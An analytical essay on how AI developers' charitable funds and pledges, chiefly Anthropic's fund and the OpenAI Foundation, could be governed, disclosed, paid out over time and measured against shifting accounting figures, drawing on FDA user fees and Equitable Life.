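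Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, describes an economic plan in which Anthropic considers three levels of American unemployment: 5%, 10% and "unprecedented". The rate at the time was 4.3%. In a labour force of 170 million, a rise to 10% would put about 9.7 million more people out of work. Paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost about $290 billion, so Anthropic's fund, at its IPO value, would run out in three months. A private fund of that size can still test ideas and help people whom public programmes miss. Wolfolds likewise wants such payments to supplement unemployment insurance and retraining.

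Anthropic's $200 million for research on jobs pays for policy trials and evaluations, so displaced workers would benefit mainly if governments acted on the results. Anthropic announced the $200 million four months before the fund existed, although UA.News calls it the fund's first commitment. Counting it both separately and as part of the fund would overstate the total Anthropic has promised.

### The public: gifts of shares, wealth funds and taxes

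Paying everyone avoids having to identify victims. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that it give the shares directly to the public. A day later he promised a SpaceX share in 2027 to "every kid in America" and called it the first of many. The National estimates the cost at about $10.7 billion, for 73 million children at $146.03 a share. It describes Musk as the world's first trillionaire, and the cost would be roughly 1% of a trillion-dollar fortune.

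Musk's promise has the advantage that each recipient can tell whether the share has arrived, and nobody at SpaceX chooses which causes benefit. But he did not say on what date a child must be under 18, who would hold the share or when the child could sell it. The shares could be distributed through Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. The Treasury hoped to enrol up to 60 million children automatically, which would leave about 13 million to reach some other way. Pollard reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one Anthropic co-founder will also donate to the programme.

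Anthropic's fund, divided equally among America's children, would give each about $960. Divided among all 340 million Americans, it would give each about $207, and among everyone in the world, less than $9. Paying everyone the same amount is fair in an obvious way, but a single company's gift is too small for such payments to do much.

A public wealth fund holds assets on behalf of the population and pays out some of the returns. According to Boston 25 News, OpenAI proposed one in April 2026 that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and distribute its returns directly to people. Sam Altman also met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public ownership stake in AI companies. Spreading the fund across companies makes sense because the public would gain whichever developer succeeded.

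The difficulty with a public wealth fund is getting enough stock into it. To pay every American $1,000 a year from a 4% return, a fund would need about $8.5 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation's stake and Anthropic's fund were together worth about $200 billion at their starting values. At the same return, that would pay each American about $24 a year. A serious public wealth fund would therefore need compulsory contributions or a great deal of tax money, and a proposal for one commits its author to very little unless it says who would supply the assets.

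Dario Amodei has been more willing to mention taxes. In a June 2026 essay, he suggested funding a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. Anthropic's accompanying plan lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity as ways to deal with unprecedented unemployment.

A tax has several advantages over a pledge. Larch pays $20 million in tax but would give only $0.7 million under a pledge of 1% of net profit. Raising the tax rate on its $90 million of pre-tax profit by one percentage point would collect another $0.9 million. Larch's rivals would face the same increase, its next chief executive couldn't cancel it, and elected representatives would choose who benefits. But a profit tax collects nothing from a developer with no taxable profit, and each government mainly looks after its own citizens, as O'Keefe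 and colleagues pointed out.

Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for suggesting measures that could cost them money. But they owe nothing under these proposals until a legislature acts. A better test of their sincerity will come when a bill specifies a rate or a number of shares and their lobbyists have to support or oppose it.

### Governments and regulators

Voluntary gifts from developers are a bad way to fund regulators, even though regulators need money to hire people who understand frontier models and developers have plenty. Suppose the developer Larch gives its regulator $20 million a year, which pays half the inspectors, and the inspectors then consider delaying Larch's next model. Larch could legally stop the gift. Even if the inspectors ignored that risk, outsiders could not be sure that they had. American federal agencies generally may not supplement their budgets with outside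 money unless Congress has authorised it.

Gifts to other parts of government raise a milder version of the problem. UA.News reports that Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November 2026, separately from its fund. The city doesn't approve AI models, but it does tax Anthropic and issue it permits. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that the company also gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. Even people who support such rules may be uneasy that a regulated company is helping to choose who writes them.

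A compulsory fee avoids much of this. The law sets the amount, every firm in the same position pays it, and the regulator keeps the money even if it rejects the product. American drug review has worked this way since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Every five years the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) negotiates with drug companies over what the fees will pay for and how quickly it will aim to review applications, and Congress then renews the law. The law fixes a total for each year, which the FDA adjusts for inflation and workload. A fifth of the total comes from fees on new applications and the rest from annual fees on approved drugs. In the 2025 fiscal year, an application with clinical data cost about $4.3 million and the annual fee was about $404,000 per product. The law also requires a minimum level of taxpayer funding, so that fees can't replace it.

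The same formula is easy to apply to AI. Suppose a regulator needs $200 million a year and expects to review 10 new models while 80 are already on the market. It collects $40 million from the new models, or $4 million each, and $160 million from the existing ones, or $2 million each. Larch, with one new model and two older ones, owes $8 million whether or not the regulator approves the new model.

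Drug reviews did become much faster. The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in 1985–1992 to 3.5% of those approved in 1993–2000. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost through drugs that later proved unsafe.

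Other studies are less reassuring. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval* (Frank and colleagues, 2014) followed drugs for up to 16 years. Of those approved after the fee law, 26.7% received a new warning of the most serious kind or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. Better monitoring could explain part of the increase. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. However, there were few withdrawals, so the true ratio could be far lower or higher, and FDA staff disputed the data.

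The fees seem to have done more good than harm, and the deadlines attached to them look riskier than the money. Drug companies help negotiate those deadlines, and the FDA relies on fees for about two thirds of its spending on human drugs, so it can't easily refuse a renewal. An AI regulator could copy the fees without giving developers a say in how long reviews take. It would also need enough public money to keep operating if the fee law lapsed.

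### Who directs the Anthropic fund and the OpenAI Foundation

Three of Anthropic's co-founders and Neil Buddy Shah reportedly direct the Anthropic fund. Shah chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to Anthropic, the trustees own none of its stock, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time. By contrast, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) values each founder's stake at more than $20 billion. If the fund's four directors decide by majority, the founders can outvote Shah whenever they agree, for instance on whether to finance a study that could reduce Claude's sales.

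Anthropic's board has authority over the company that owns the fund, so in principle it can restrain the fund's directors. The trust elects most of that board, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that it can also remove the directors it elects. The founders' special share carries enough votes to elect the other three. Shah's double role is awkward because he leads the trust, which elects most of the directors who oversee his work at the fund. The trustees appoint their own successors, and Zinner notes that they can renew their one-year terms without limit.

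NPR reports that shareholders can dissolve the trust if all seven founders and the holders of a majority of the voting shares agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over safety. The same could happen in a dispute over the fund's money. Displaced workers, outside researchers and the public have no seat at any level of this structure.

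The OpenAI Foundation is legally separate from the company, but the same people largely run both. After the October 2025 recapitalisation, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Delaware's attorney general required the Foundation to have at least two directors outside the company's board within a year. Most of the Foundation's directors would still have duties to a company whose interests may differ from the Foundation's.

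Several of the Foundation's managers also came from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, heads the programme that includes model safety, and Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice-president, leads work with nonprofits. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the medical programme, came instead from Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million in grants. Zaremba's technical knowledge is an asset, but a laboratory that had just published serious faults in OpenAI's models would have to ask him for its next grant. The Foundation could solve this by letting an outside panel decide on any grant for testing OpenAI's products.

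### What each kind of fund must disclose

Anthropic chose a limited liability company (LLC), whereas large donors have traditionally set up private foundations. Many of its employees will probably use donor-advised funds, since Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy. American law requires very different levels of disclosure from LLCs, private foundations and donor-advised funds.

| | Company-owned LLC | Private foundation | Donor-advised fund |
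|---|---|---|---|
| Annual public return | None of its own | Yes | One return covers all the provider's accounts |
| Grants | Voluntary | Recipient, amount and purpose of each | Provider lists larger grants, but not whose account paid |
| Large donors' names | Voluntary | Public | Not public |
| Pay of those in charge | Voluntary | Public | Public for the provider's senior staff |
| Campaign donations | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

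As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish accounts. These would show a very large charitable expense but wouldn't have to name every charity that received money. Nondisclosure is less concerning in an employee's donor-advised fund, because a private person who gives away her own shares has a better claim to privacy than a corporation that wants public credit for its generosity.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, complained that Anthropic was trying to win public favour through the LLC while "still holding control and resisting disclosure". Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor, sees a "gray area" when an LLC spends money on something other than traditional charity, because it is then unclear how the public benefits. Experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said that the company has wide freedom to decide how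 to measure its benefit to society.

Defenders of the LLC say it can do things a charity can't. Katherina Rosqueta, who directs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, stresses its flexibility, and Mittendorf agrees that it can make payments to individuals that a charity couldn't. An LLC also doesn't have to meet a foundation's minimum yearly payout. The tax treatment is fairly reasonable too. Anthropic can claim a deduction only once the shares reach a public charity, so taxpayers don't subsidise stock that sits in the fund. A private foundation might also have to sell most of its Anthropic shares within several years, because American law limits a foundation's holdings in a business that its insiders control.

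These are good reasons for choosing an LLC, but none of them requires secrecy. Anthropic could publish everything a private foundation must without making it harder to pay displaced workers. The company plans to say more about the fund's governance, according to The Straits Times. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but is waiting for evidence of what the fund does.

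A drafter who keeps the LLC form can write the missing duties into its operating agreement. Most of the fund's directors should neither work for the developer nor own its stock, and they should all stay out of decisions that affect their own wealth. The fund should publish every grant above, say, $10,000, with the reasons for it. Its ban on lobbying and political giving also needs tighter wording, because it covers only the equity the fund holds, not cash it might receive from elsewhere. The ban also leaves the parent company free to make another gift like the one to Public First.

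## Spreading payments over time

After choosing its recipients, a fund must decide how much to pay them each year. A laboratory that hires a researcher for three years must pay her every month, and a household plans its rent around the regular payments it expects. A fund that owns only one AI company's stock will struggle to make steady payments. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November 2026, less than a week after listing, and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). On 4 December they closed at $126, just above the price at which Anthropic's board may first add to its fund, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

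The fund's 847 million shares were therefore worth about $63 billion at the lowest point and $107 billion nine days later. A promise to pay out 5% of the fund could have meant $3.1 billion or $5.3 billion, depending on which day's price was used. Stock in an older company can move just as abruptly. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, which holds about 59 million Nvidia shares, gained roughly $2.3 billion in one day when the stock rose more than 30%, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Comeback Triggers $2 Billion Windfall*.

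### Five payout rules

A payout rule fixes how much of a fund goes out each year. The simplest one pays a set percentage of whatever the fund is worth now:

payment = rate × current value

A fund that pays out a fixed fraction of what it has left can't run out of money. But if the stock halves, so does the payment.

Many American universities apply the rate to an average, often of three years' values:

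payment = rate × (this year's value + last year's value + the value the year before) ÷ 3

This is a form of smoothing, which means making payments vary less than the value they are based on. When the fund's value changes, the payment takes three years to fully reflect the change.

Yale University gives most of the weight to what its departments received last year. James Tobin, a Yale economist, supplied the reasoning in *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974), where he argued that trustees should spend only what the endowment can sustain for every later generation. With an 80% weight on last year's payment, which Yale has used for many years, the formula is:

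payment = 80% × last year's payment, raised for inflation + 20% × rate × current value

If the fund's value changes and stays at its new level, the payment adjusts by a fifth of the remaining difference each year, so it makes about half of the full adjustment in three years.

Norway's government has followed a rule of its own since 2001 for the fund in which it saves the country's oil money. Over time, it may spend the fund's expected real return, meaning the return after inflation:

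payment = expected real return × current value

Norway's government estimated its fund's long-run real return at 4% a year until 2017 and has used 3% since. If the estimate is right and the government spends only that return on average, the fund keeps its purchasing power indefinitely. The government can spend more in a recession, and it can spread the effect of a large change in the fund's value over several years. Norway can make a sensible estimate because the fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies. Nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the long-run return on a single AI developer, so an AI fund would need to sell much of its stock in the developer before it could use this rule.

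American private foundations also have a legal minimum annual payout, which Congress introduced in 1969 and has set at 5% of investment assets since 1981. A foundation has until the end of the following year to pay what it owes, and then faces a tax on any shortfall. JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025 and ended the year with about $16 billion. That is roughly 2.5%, which doesn't prove a violation because the foundation can make up the difference later. More than three quarters of the money went to a school organisation that Musk had founded. The minimum speeds up payments but doesn't guarantee that they go to independent recipients.

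Neither of the large AI funds has to meet the minimum payout rule for private foundations. Anthropic's fund is an LLC, and the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, as The New York Times noted in a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### One fund under three rules

Suppose a fund owns 845 million shares, about as many as Anthropic's, and the price in four successive years is $83, $125, $60 and $90. The table shows what the fund pays under each rule at a 5% rate. In the first year the fund has no history, so every rule gives the same payment. In the second, the average covers only two years. The Yale-type rule uses the 80% weight and leaves out inflation. The table ignores any shares the fund sells.

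| Year | Share price | Fund's value | 5% of current value | 5% of three-year average | Yale-type rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $83 | $70.1 billion | $3.51 billion | $3.51 billion | $3.51 billion |
| 2 | $125 | $105.6 billion | $5.28 billion | $4.39 billion | $3.86 billion |
| 3 | $60 | $50.7 billion | $2.54 billion | $3.77 billion | $3.60 billion |
| 4 | $90 | $76.1 billion | $3.80 billion | $3.87 billion | $3.64 billion |
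| Total | | | $15.13 billion | $15.55 billion | $14.60 billion |

In the third year the payment falls by 52% under the current-value rule, 14% under the average rule and 7% under the Yale-type rule. A laboratory could manage a 7% cut by leaving a few posts empty, but a 52% cut would force it to close programmes, and the researchers who left would probably not come back when the price recovered.

But smooth payments can make it hard to see how fast the fund is being used up. In the third year, the $3.77 billion paid under the average rule is 7.4% of the fund's value at that point, and the Yale-type payment is 7.1%. Someone who saw only the payments might not notice that the fund had lost half its value. In the second year, by contrast, the Yale-type rule pays recipients only 3.7% of a fund that has just grown much larger.

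Averages also produce payment changes that make little sense to recipients. If the price stays at $90 in a fifth year, the payment under the average rule drops from $3.87 billion to $3.38 billion only because the $125 price is no longer in the average. Under the Yale-type rule, the payment would rise slightly, which is easier to explain to a grantee.

Smoothing also costs more for a fund that sells shares only as it needs cash. Under the current-value rule, the fund sells about 42 million shares every year. To make the Yale-type payments, it would sell 31 million shares at $125 and 60 million at $60, so it would sell the most shares when the price was lowest. Over the four years it would get an average of about $84 a share, compared with $89.50 under the current-value rule.

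The fund can solve this by keeping a cash reserve. It can sell 42 million shares every year, whatever the price, and make the Yale-type payments from the proceeds. In the second year it would raise $5.28 billion, pay out $3.86 billion and keep $1.42 billion. That reserve would more than cover the $1.06 billion gap in the third year.

No formula protects recipients if the company fails. If the share price fell to zero in the third year, the Yale-type rule would still call for a payment of $3.09 billion, but the fund would have only its $1.42 billion reserve. Universities and Norway can smooth their spending safely because their investments are very unlikely to lose all their value at once.

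### Smoothing by judgement: with-profits insurance

An outsider who knows a fund's value can check any of these formulas. British life insurers smoothed payments for about two centuries mainly using their own judgement, through a product called with-profits insurance. A customer paid regular premiums, and the insurer pooled them and invested much of the money in shares. Each year the insurer added a bonus to the policy and could not later take that bonus away. It usually paid a final bonus when the policy ended, and it could change the size of that bonus until it was paid.

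The insurer kept back part of the return in good years to use in bad ones. Suppose a customer has £10,000 in a policy and the insurer adds 4% every year. If the investments behind the policy earn 12% in the first year, they are worth £11,200 and the policy £10,400, which leaves a reserve of £800. If the investments lose 4% in the second year, they fall to £10,752 while the policy grows to £10,816, which uses up the reserve and leaves the insurer £64 short.

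The customer sees two bonuses of 4% and no sign of the shortage. An insurer that wants to look generous can keep adding bonuses for years in the hope that markets will rise enough to cover the shortage, much as a company can smooth its reported earnings. If it has other customers' money to draw on, the shortage can go unnoticed until too many people ask for their savings.

### How Equitable Life over-promised

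The Equitable Life Assurance Society, founded in 1762, was the world's oldest mutual life insurer. It belonged to its policyholders and had no shareholders who could put in more money. Its managers took pride in paying each generation of customers a full share of the returns, so they kept a much smaller reserve than many competitors. That made its results look excellent, and it grew quickly in the 1980s and 1990s.

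From the 1950s until 1988, Equitable also sold pensions with a guaranteed annuity rate, the rate at which a customer could turn savings into a yearly income for life. If the guaranteed rate was 11% and the market rate later fell to 8%, a customer with £100,000 in savings could claim £11,000 a year, while one without the guarantee would get £8,000. By the mid-1990s, lower interest rates and longer lives had made such guarantees valuable.

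Equitable responded by cutting the final bonus of customers who used the guarantee. In the example, it would reduce the £100,000 to about £72,700, so the customer would get only £8,000 even at 11%. Equitable considered this a fair use of its discretion, since no other customer had to pay for the guarantee. In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled the practice unlawful. The judgment cost Equitable about £1.5 billion, which it did not have in reserve. It tried to sell itself, found no buyer and stopped taking new business on 8 December 2000. The following July it cut the value of its with-profits pensions by 16%.

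The judges did not create the shortage. Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge who led the Treasury's inquiry, reported in 2004 that Equitable had for years credited policyholders with more than its assets could support. Its statements showed customers a total that included final bonuses it had no duty to pay, and many customers thought the whole total belonged to them. For much of the 1990s, one man was both chief executive and the actuary responsible for checking that the society could meet its promises. The rest of the board did not understand the finances well enough to challenge him. Penrose concluded that the society was the "author of its own misfortunes" and that poor regulation was a secondary factor.

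Ann Abraham, the Parliamentary Ombudsman, criticised the regulators more strongly. In *Equitable Life: a decade of regulatory failure* (2008), she made ten findings of maladministration against the public bodies that had supervised the society and recommended compensation. The government later estimated policyholders' losses at about £4.3 billion and set aside about £1.5 billion to compensate them.

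From 2004, the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, let with-profits insurers keep their discretion but made them publish a document called *Principles and Practices of Financial Management*, which explains how they set bonuses, how far they smooth them and what they do with any surplus. Insurers had to tell policyholders every year whether they had followed it, and give notice before changing the principles. They also had to set a target range for payouts. Large insurers had to count the bonuses they expected to pay as liabilities, even when no contract required them to pay, which made over-promising much easier to spot.

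After a few good years, an AI fund's directors could easily repeat Equitable's mistake by encouraging grantees to expect money that the fund has only while the share price is high. The directors could voluntarily adopt the British rules. They would publish the payout rule, show the fund's market value next to every smoothed payment, list the grants they expect to renew as well as those they have promised, and have someone who doesn't work for the developer confirm that they followed the rule. A formula is safer still, and directors who want to depart from it can do so publicly and give a reason.

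### Giving early or giving steadily

Yale and Norway designed their rules to last forever. That is an odd aim for a fund meant to reduce the dangers of AI if the most dangerous years are the next few. At a constant share price, a fund that pays out 5% of its value each year gives away less than a quarter of its wealth in five years. If those are the years that matter, the rest of the money will come too late.

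Whether a fund should wait to spend its money depends on the return it expects and on the chance each year, *h*, that the period in which the money could make a difference will end. If the fund expects to earn 7% a year, a dollar held for another year is worth 1.07 × (1 − *h*) on average, so waiting makes sense only if *h* is below about 6.5%. Someone who sees an even chance that the period will end within five years is assuming that *h* is about 13%, and should want to spend quickly.

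A fund invested in AI stock may expect to earn more than 7% a year. If its directors expect 20%, waiting looks worthwhile until *h* reaches about 17%. People who believe that AI will advance very fast tend to believe both that the dangerous years are near, which is a reason to spend now, and that the stock will rise sharply, which is a reason to hold it. The reason to spend seems stronger for safety research, which is most useful before the company succeeds.

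Defenders of slow giving reply that the field can't absorb so much money. At the IPO price, 5% of the Anthropic fund's value would pay for nearly 12,000 outside safety researchers a year at $300,000 each, and nobody could find that many good ones by next spring. The funders also need time to grow. The Huang foundation's assets rose from $828 million at the end of 2020 to $9.2 billion in its 2024 filings, which would raise a 5% payout from about $41 million to $460 million. According to Mint, the foundation had no paid staff as of 2023.

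Recipients' limited capacity to absorb money is a good reason not to spend $70 billion in a year, but it is often a weak reason to spend only 5%. Laboratories can train more researchers if they know that the money will last, so early grants create some of the capacity that later grants need. Other recipients, including displaced workers, can use the money immediately. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied to the OpenAI Foundation for the first grants from its People-First AI Fund, and 208 got one.

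Defenders also argue that nobody knows what the world will need in ten years. A fund that gave away everything in 2021 would have chosen its grants before ChatGPT existed and had nothing left for the problems that followed. This argument is stronger, and it supports keeping some money back, but not 95% every year forever.

A fund can set different speeds for different purposes. For safety research, 10% of current value a year seems a better starting point than 5%, since it pays out about 41% of the original value in five years if the share price doesn't change. Money for displaced workers can wait until unemployment rises, provided somebody fixes in advance what level of unemployment releases it. A fund can also set a closing date, as the Gates Foundation did in 2025 when it announced that it would spend more than $200 billion and close in 2045. To close on time, it divides its value each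 year by the number of years left:

payment = current value ÷ years remaining

In the four-year example, a fund designed to spend everything by the end would sell about 211 million shares a year and pay out about $75.6 billion in total, five times as much as under the 5% rule. Its annual payments would vary between $12.7 billion and $26.4 billion, so its need for a cash reserve would be even greater than a perpetual fund's.

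### Selling the stock

All these rules assume that a fund can sell. After an IPO, a lock-up agreement prevents many shareholders from selling for a fixed time. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes the schedule in Anthropic's preliminary prospectus. Up to 316 million shares could trade on the first day, and the total could reach about 1.6 billion by the 76th day. Another 1.7 billion could follow just after the company's annual results, and up to 3 billion after its results for the first quarter of 2027, or on the 180th day if that comes sooner.

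A fund that starts selling in 2027 will therefore be selling alongside many other shareholders. The prospectus warns that even the expectation of such sales could lower the share price. A charity that needs cash before then could ask the developer for an advance. Anthropic raised about $92 billion by selling shares in its offering, and advancing $3.5 billion for the fund's first year would use less than 4% of that. The fund could repay the company in stock later.

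A developer may argue that its fund should keep all its shares because large sales also move the price. This is a stronger argument against selling everything at once than against selling gradually. Anthropic (2026) reports that investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering, including the underwriters' extra allotment. The fund's whole holding is three quarters of that, so selling it at once would be like repeating most of a record-breaking IPO. But investors traded nearly 380 million Anthropic shares on 30 November alone, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. That was an unusually busy day, but if normal trading is a quarter of that, a fund that sold 5% of its holding over a year would account for about 0.2% of daily trading. Selling everything over two years would account for under 2%.

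Investors may react more to what they think a sale means than to its size. The founders who help direct the Anthropic fund know things about the company that the public doesn't. If they suddenly sold $5 billion of stock, traders would wonder what had gone wrong. If the fund announced a year ahead that it would sell the same number of shares every week, traders would learn nothing from its sales. A fixed schedule also keeps the founders from delaying sales to protect the price of their own shares.

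A fund that sells early gives up any later gains, but it can keep its promises far more reliably. Suppose the 845-million-share fund had sold half its stock in the first year, at $83, and earned 5% a year on the proceeds. Between the second year and the third, its value would have fallen from $89.6 billion to $64 billion, or 29%, instead of 52%. By the fourth year it would have been worth $78.6 billion, slightly more than if it had kept all its stock. If the price had kept rising after $125, selling early would have left the fund with less. A fund that aims to help workers if AI companies become extremely rich therefore has some reason to hold its stock and accept the risk of a fall.

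A fund can protect individual recipients more simply. When it awards a laboratory $50 million over five years, it can sell $50 million of stock that day and buy government bonds that mature as each payment falls due. The laboratory's payments then no longer depend on the share price. A crash would reduce the number of new grants, but existing recipients would not have to dismiss staff they had already hired.

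### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation has the largest fund of this kind but hasn't published a payout rule. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for dealing with the risks that AI creates. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) noted in December that the foundation hadn't said how quickly it would grant the money, and Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, found that there was still no time frame in March. Only part of the $1 billion or more that Taylor announced that month for the following year counts towards the $25 billion.

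| Period | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grants by OpenAI's nonprofit | $7.6 million |
| 2025 | Grants to more than 200 organisations | About $41 million |
| October 2025 | Commitment without a timetable | $25 billion |
| March 2026 | Expected investment over the next year | At least $1 billion |
| About April to early December 2026 | Grant commitments approved | $1 billion |
| Same eight months | Money paid out | Several hundred million dollars |

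The 2024 figure comes from the nonprofit's tax return, in which OpenAI lists $7,610,333 in grants. The 2025 figure comes from the next return, as quoted by Slashdot. The 2026 figures are less certain. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) gives them in an account of the New York Times report. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* credits them to the tax return, but that return stops at the end of 2025, so they must come from elsewhere, most likely the Foundation itself.

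If they are right, the Foundation approved its first $1 billion about four months early. That was fast for an organisation that began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Beaty reports that the expenses of OpenAI's nonprofit had fallen from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit arm. But by December, recipients had received only part of the approved money.

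The payments are small compared with the Foundation's wealth. According to the tax return, the Foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. One billion dollars is 0.6% of the $167 billion total. A private foundation with the same assets would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year.

The rate may be even lower at today's value. denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI is seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the Foundation still owned 26%, its stake would be worth $325 billion, and $1 billion would be 0.3% of that. New share sales have probably reduced the Foundation's percentage, so the true rate is likely a little higher.

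A commitment fixed in dollars also becomes a smaller share of the donor's holding as the stock rises. The Foundation's $25 billion commitment was 19% of its $130 billion stake when it was made, but $25 billion is less than 8% of $325 billion. The share of the Foundation's wealth definitely promised to the public has fallen by more than half, although nobody has broken the commitment. A commitment of 19% of the shares would have grown in value with the stock.

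The Foundation has a practical excuse for going slowly. OpenAI's stock is not publicly traded, and Business Today reports that Altman delayed the company's IPO to address safety concerns. The Foundation can sell to private investors, but $25 billion is more than OpenAI is trying to raise, and an investor who buys the Foundation's shares puts no cash into OpenAI. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board, so it will not be eager to compete with the company for investors' money. But it could sell a lot of stock without giving up control of OpenAI.

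None of this prevents the Foundation from publishing a timetable. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years. If the Foundation paid $1 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second, $3 billion in the third, $4 billion in the fourth and $5 billion in each of the next three, it would finish by March 2033. Even the largest payment would be only 3% of the stake's value at the end of 2025. The Foundation could postpone a payment if OpenAI's valuation fell by half, as long as it stated that condition in advance. Taylor (2025) announced the recapitalisation in *Built to benefit everyone* and said that it gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". If the Foundation believes that artificial general intelligence is coming, it should be willing to say how much of the $25 billion it will have paid by then.

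## How reported value can be bent, and how to prevent it

Before a payout schedule can divide a fund's money, someone has to work out how much the developer owes, and the developer's own accountants produce most of the numbers. Even if they follow every rule, they can arrive at very different amounts depending on which line of the accounts the pledge is based on.

### One half-year, five bases

Suppose Anthropic had promised 5% of what it earned in the first half of 2026. The amount owed would depend on which figure counted as earnings. The company took in $16.286 billion in revenue, as Rijo reports from its October filing, but lost $693 million on operations and $80.748 billion overall. It also reported adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Mowshowitz puts its cash flow at $3.9 billion.

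| Base | First half of 2026 | 5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16,286 million | $814 million |
| Cash flow | $3,900 million | $195 million |
| Adjusted operating income | $1,600 million | $80 million |
| Operating result | Loss of $693 million | Nothing |
| Net result | Loss of $80,748 million | Nothing |

Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out some costs, mainly the stock it gives its staff. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026), that stock cost $2.2 billion, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the operating loss and the adjusted profit.

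About $72.4 billion of Anthropic's net loss came from largely non-cash changes in fair value (TheWrap, *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*, 2026). Accounting rules required Anthropic to record these changes as an expense (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). The loss is therefore not evidence of manipulation, especially since a company about to sell shares would much rather report a profit.

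Even if a pledge based on net profit had excluded fair-value changes, it would have paid nothing, because a loss of about $8.3 billion would have remained. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) lists $10.4 billion of other expenses in the first nine months of the year, mainly from recording assets and liabilities under financing agreements with partners. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's profitable second quarter still ended in a net loss of $66.3 billion. A drafter who wants to share what the business earns should start from the operating result, which excludes both the fair-value changes and the other expenses.

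Old losses can also reduce later payments. Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge* (2026) puts Anthropic's accumulated deficit at $132.9 billion by the end of June, of which $113.2 billion came from fair-value changes. Many tax systems let a company deduct past losses from new profits. If a pledge allowed this too, Anthropic could earn $10 billion a year for 13 years and owe nothing under the pledge.

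Revenue is harder to shrink, but companies measure it differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and the platform's cut as a cost. INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch* reports that OpenAI counts only what it keeps after paying Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, revenue is $100 under the first method and $80 under the second, although the developer's profit is the same. A developer that promised 5% of revenue would owe $5 or $4 on that sale, depending on the method.

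Managers can shift cash flow between years by changing the date of a payment. If Larch pays January's $50 million chip bill in December, its cash flow for the earlier year falls by $50 million.

### Moving profit to another company or another year

A developer can also shift profit to an affiliate that the pledge doesn't cover. Suppose Larch's pledge covers only the parent company. The parent transfers the rights to its model to an affiliate in a low-tax country and pays the affiliate $60 million a year to use them. The parent's operating profit falls from $100 million to $40 million, while the group earns as much as before.

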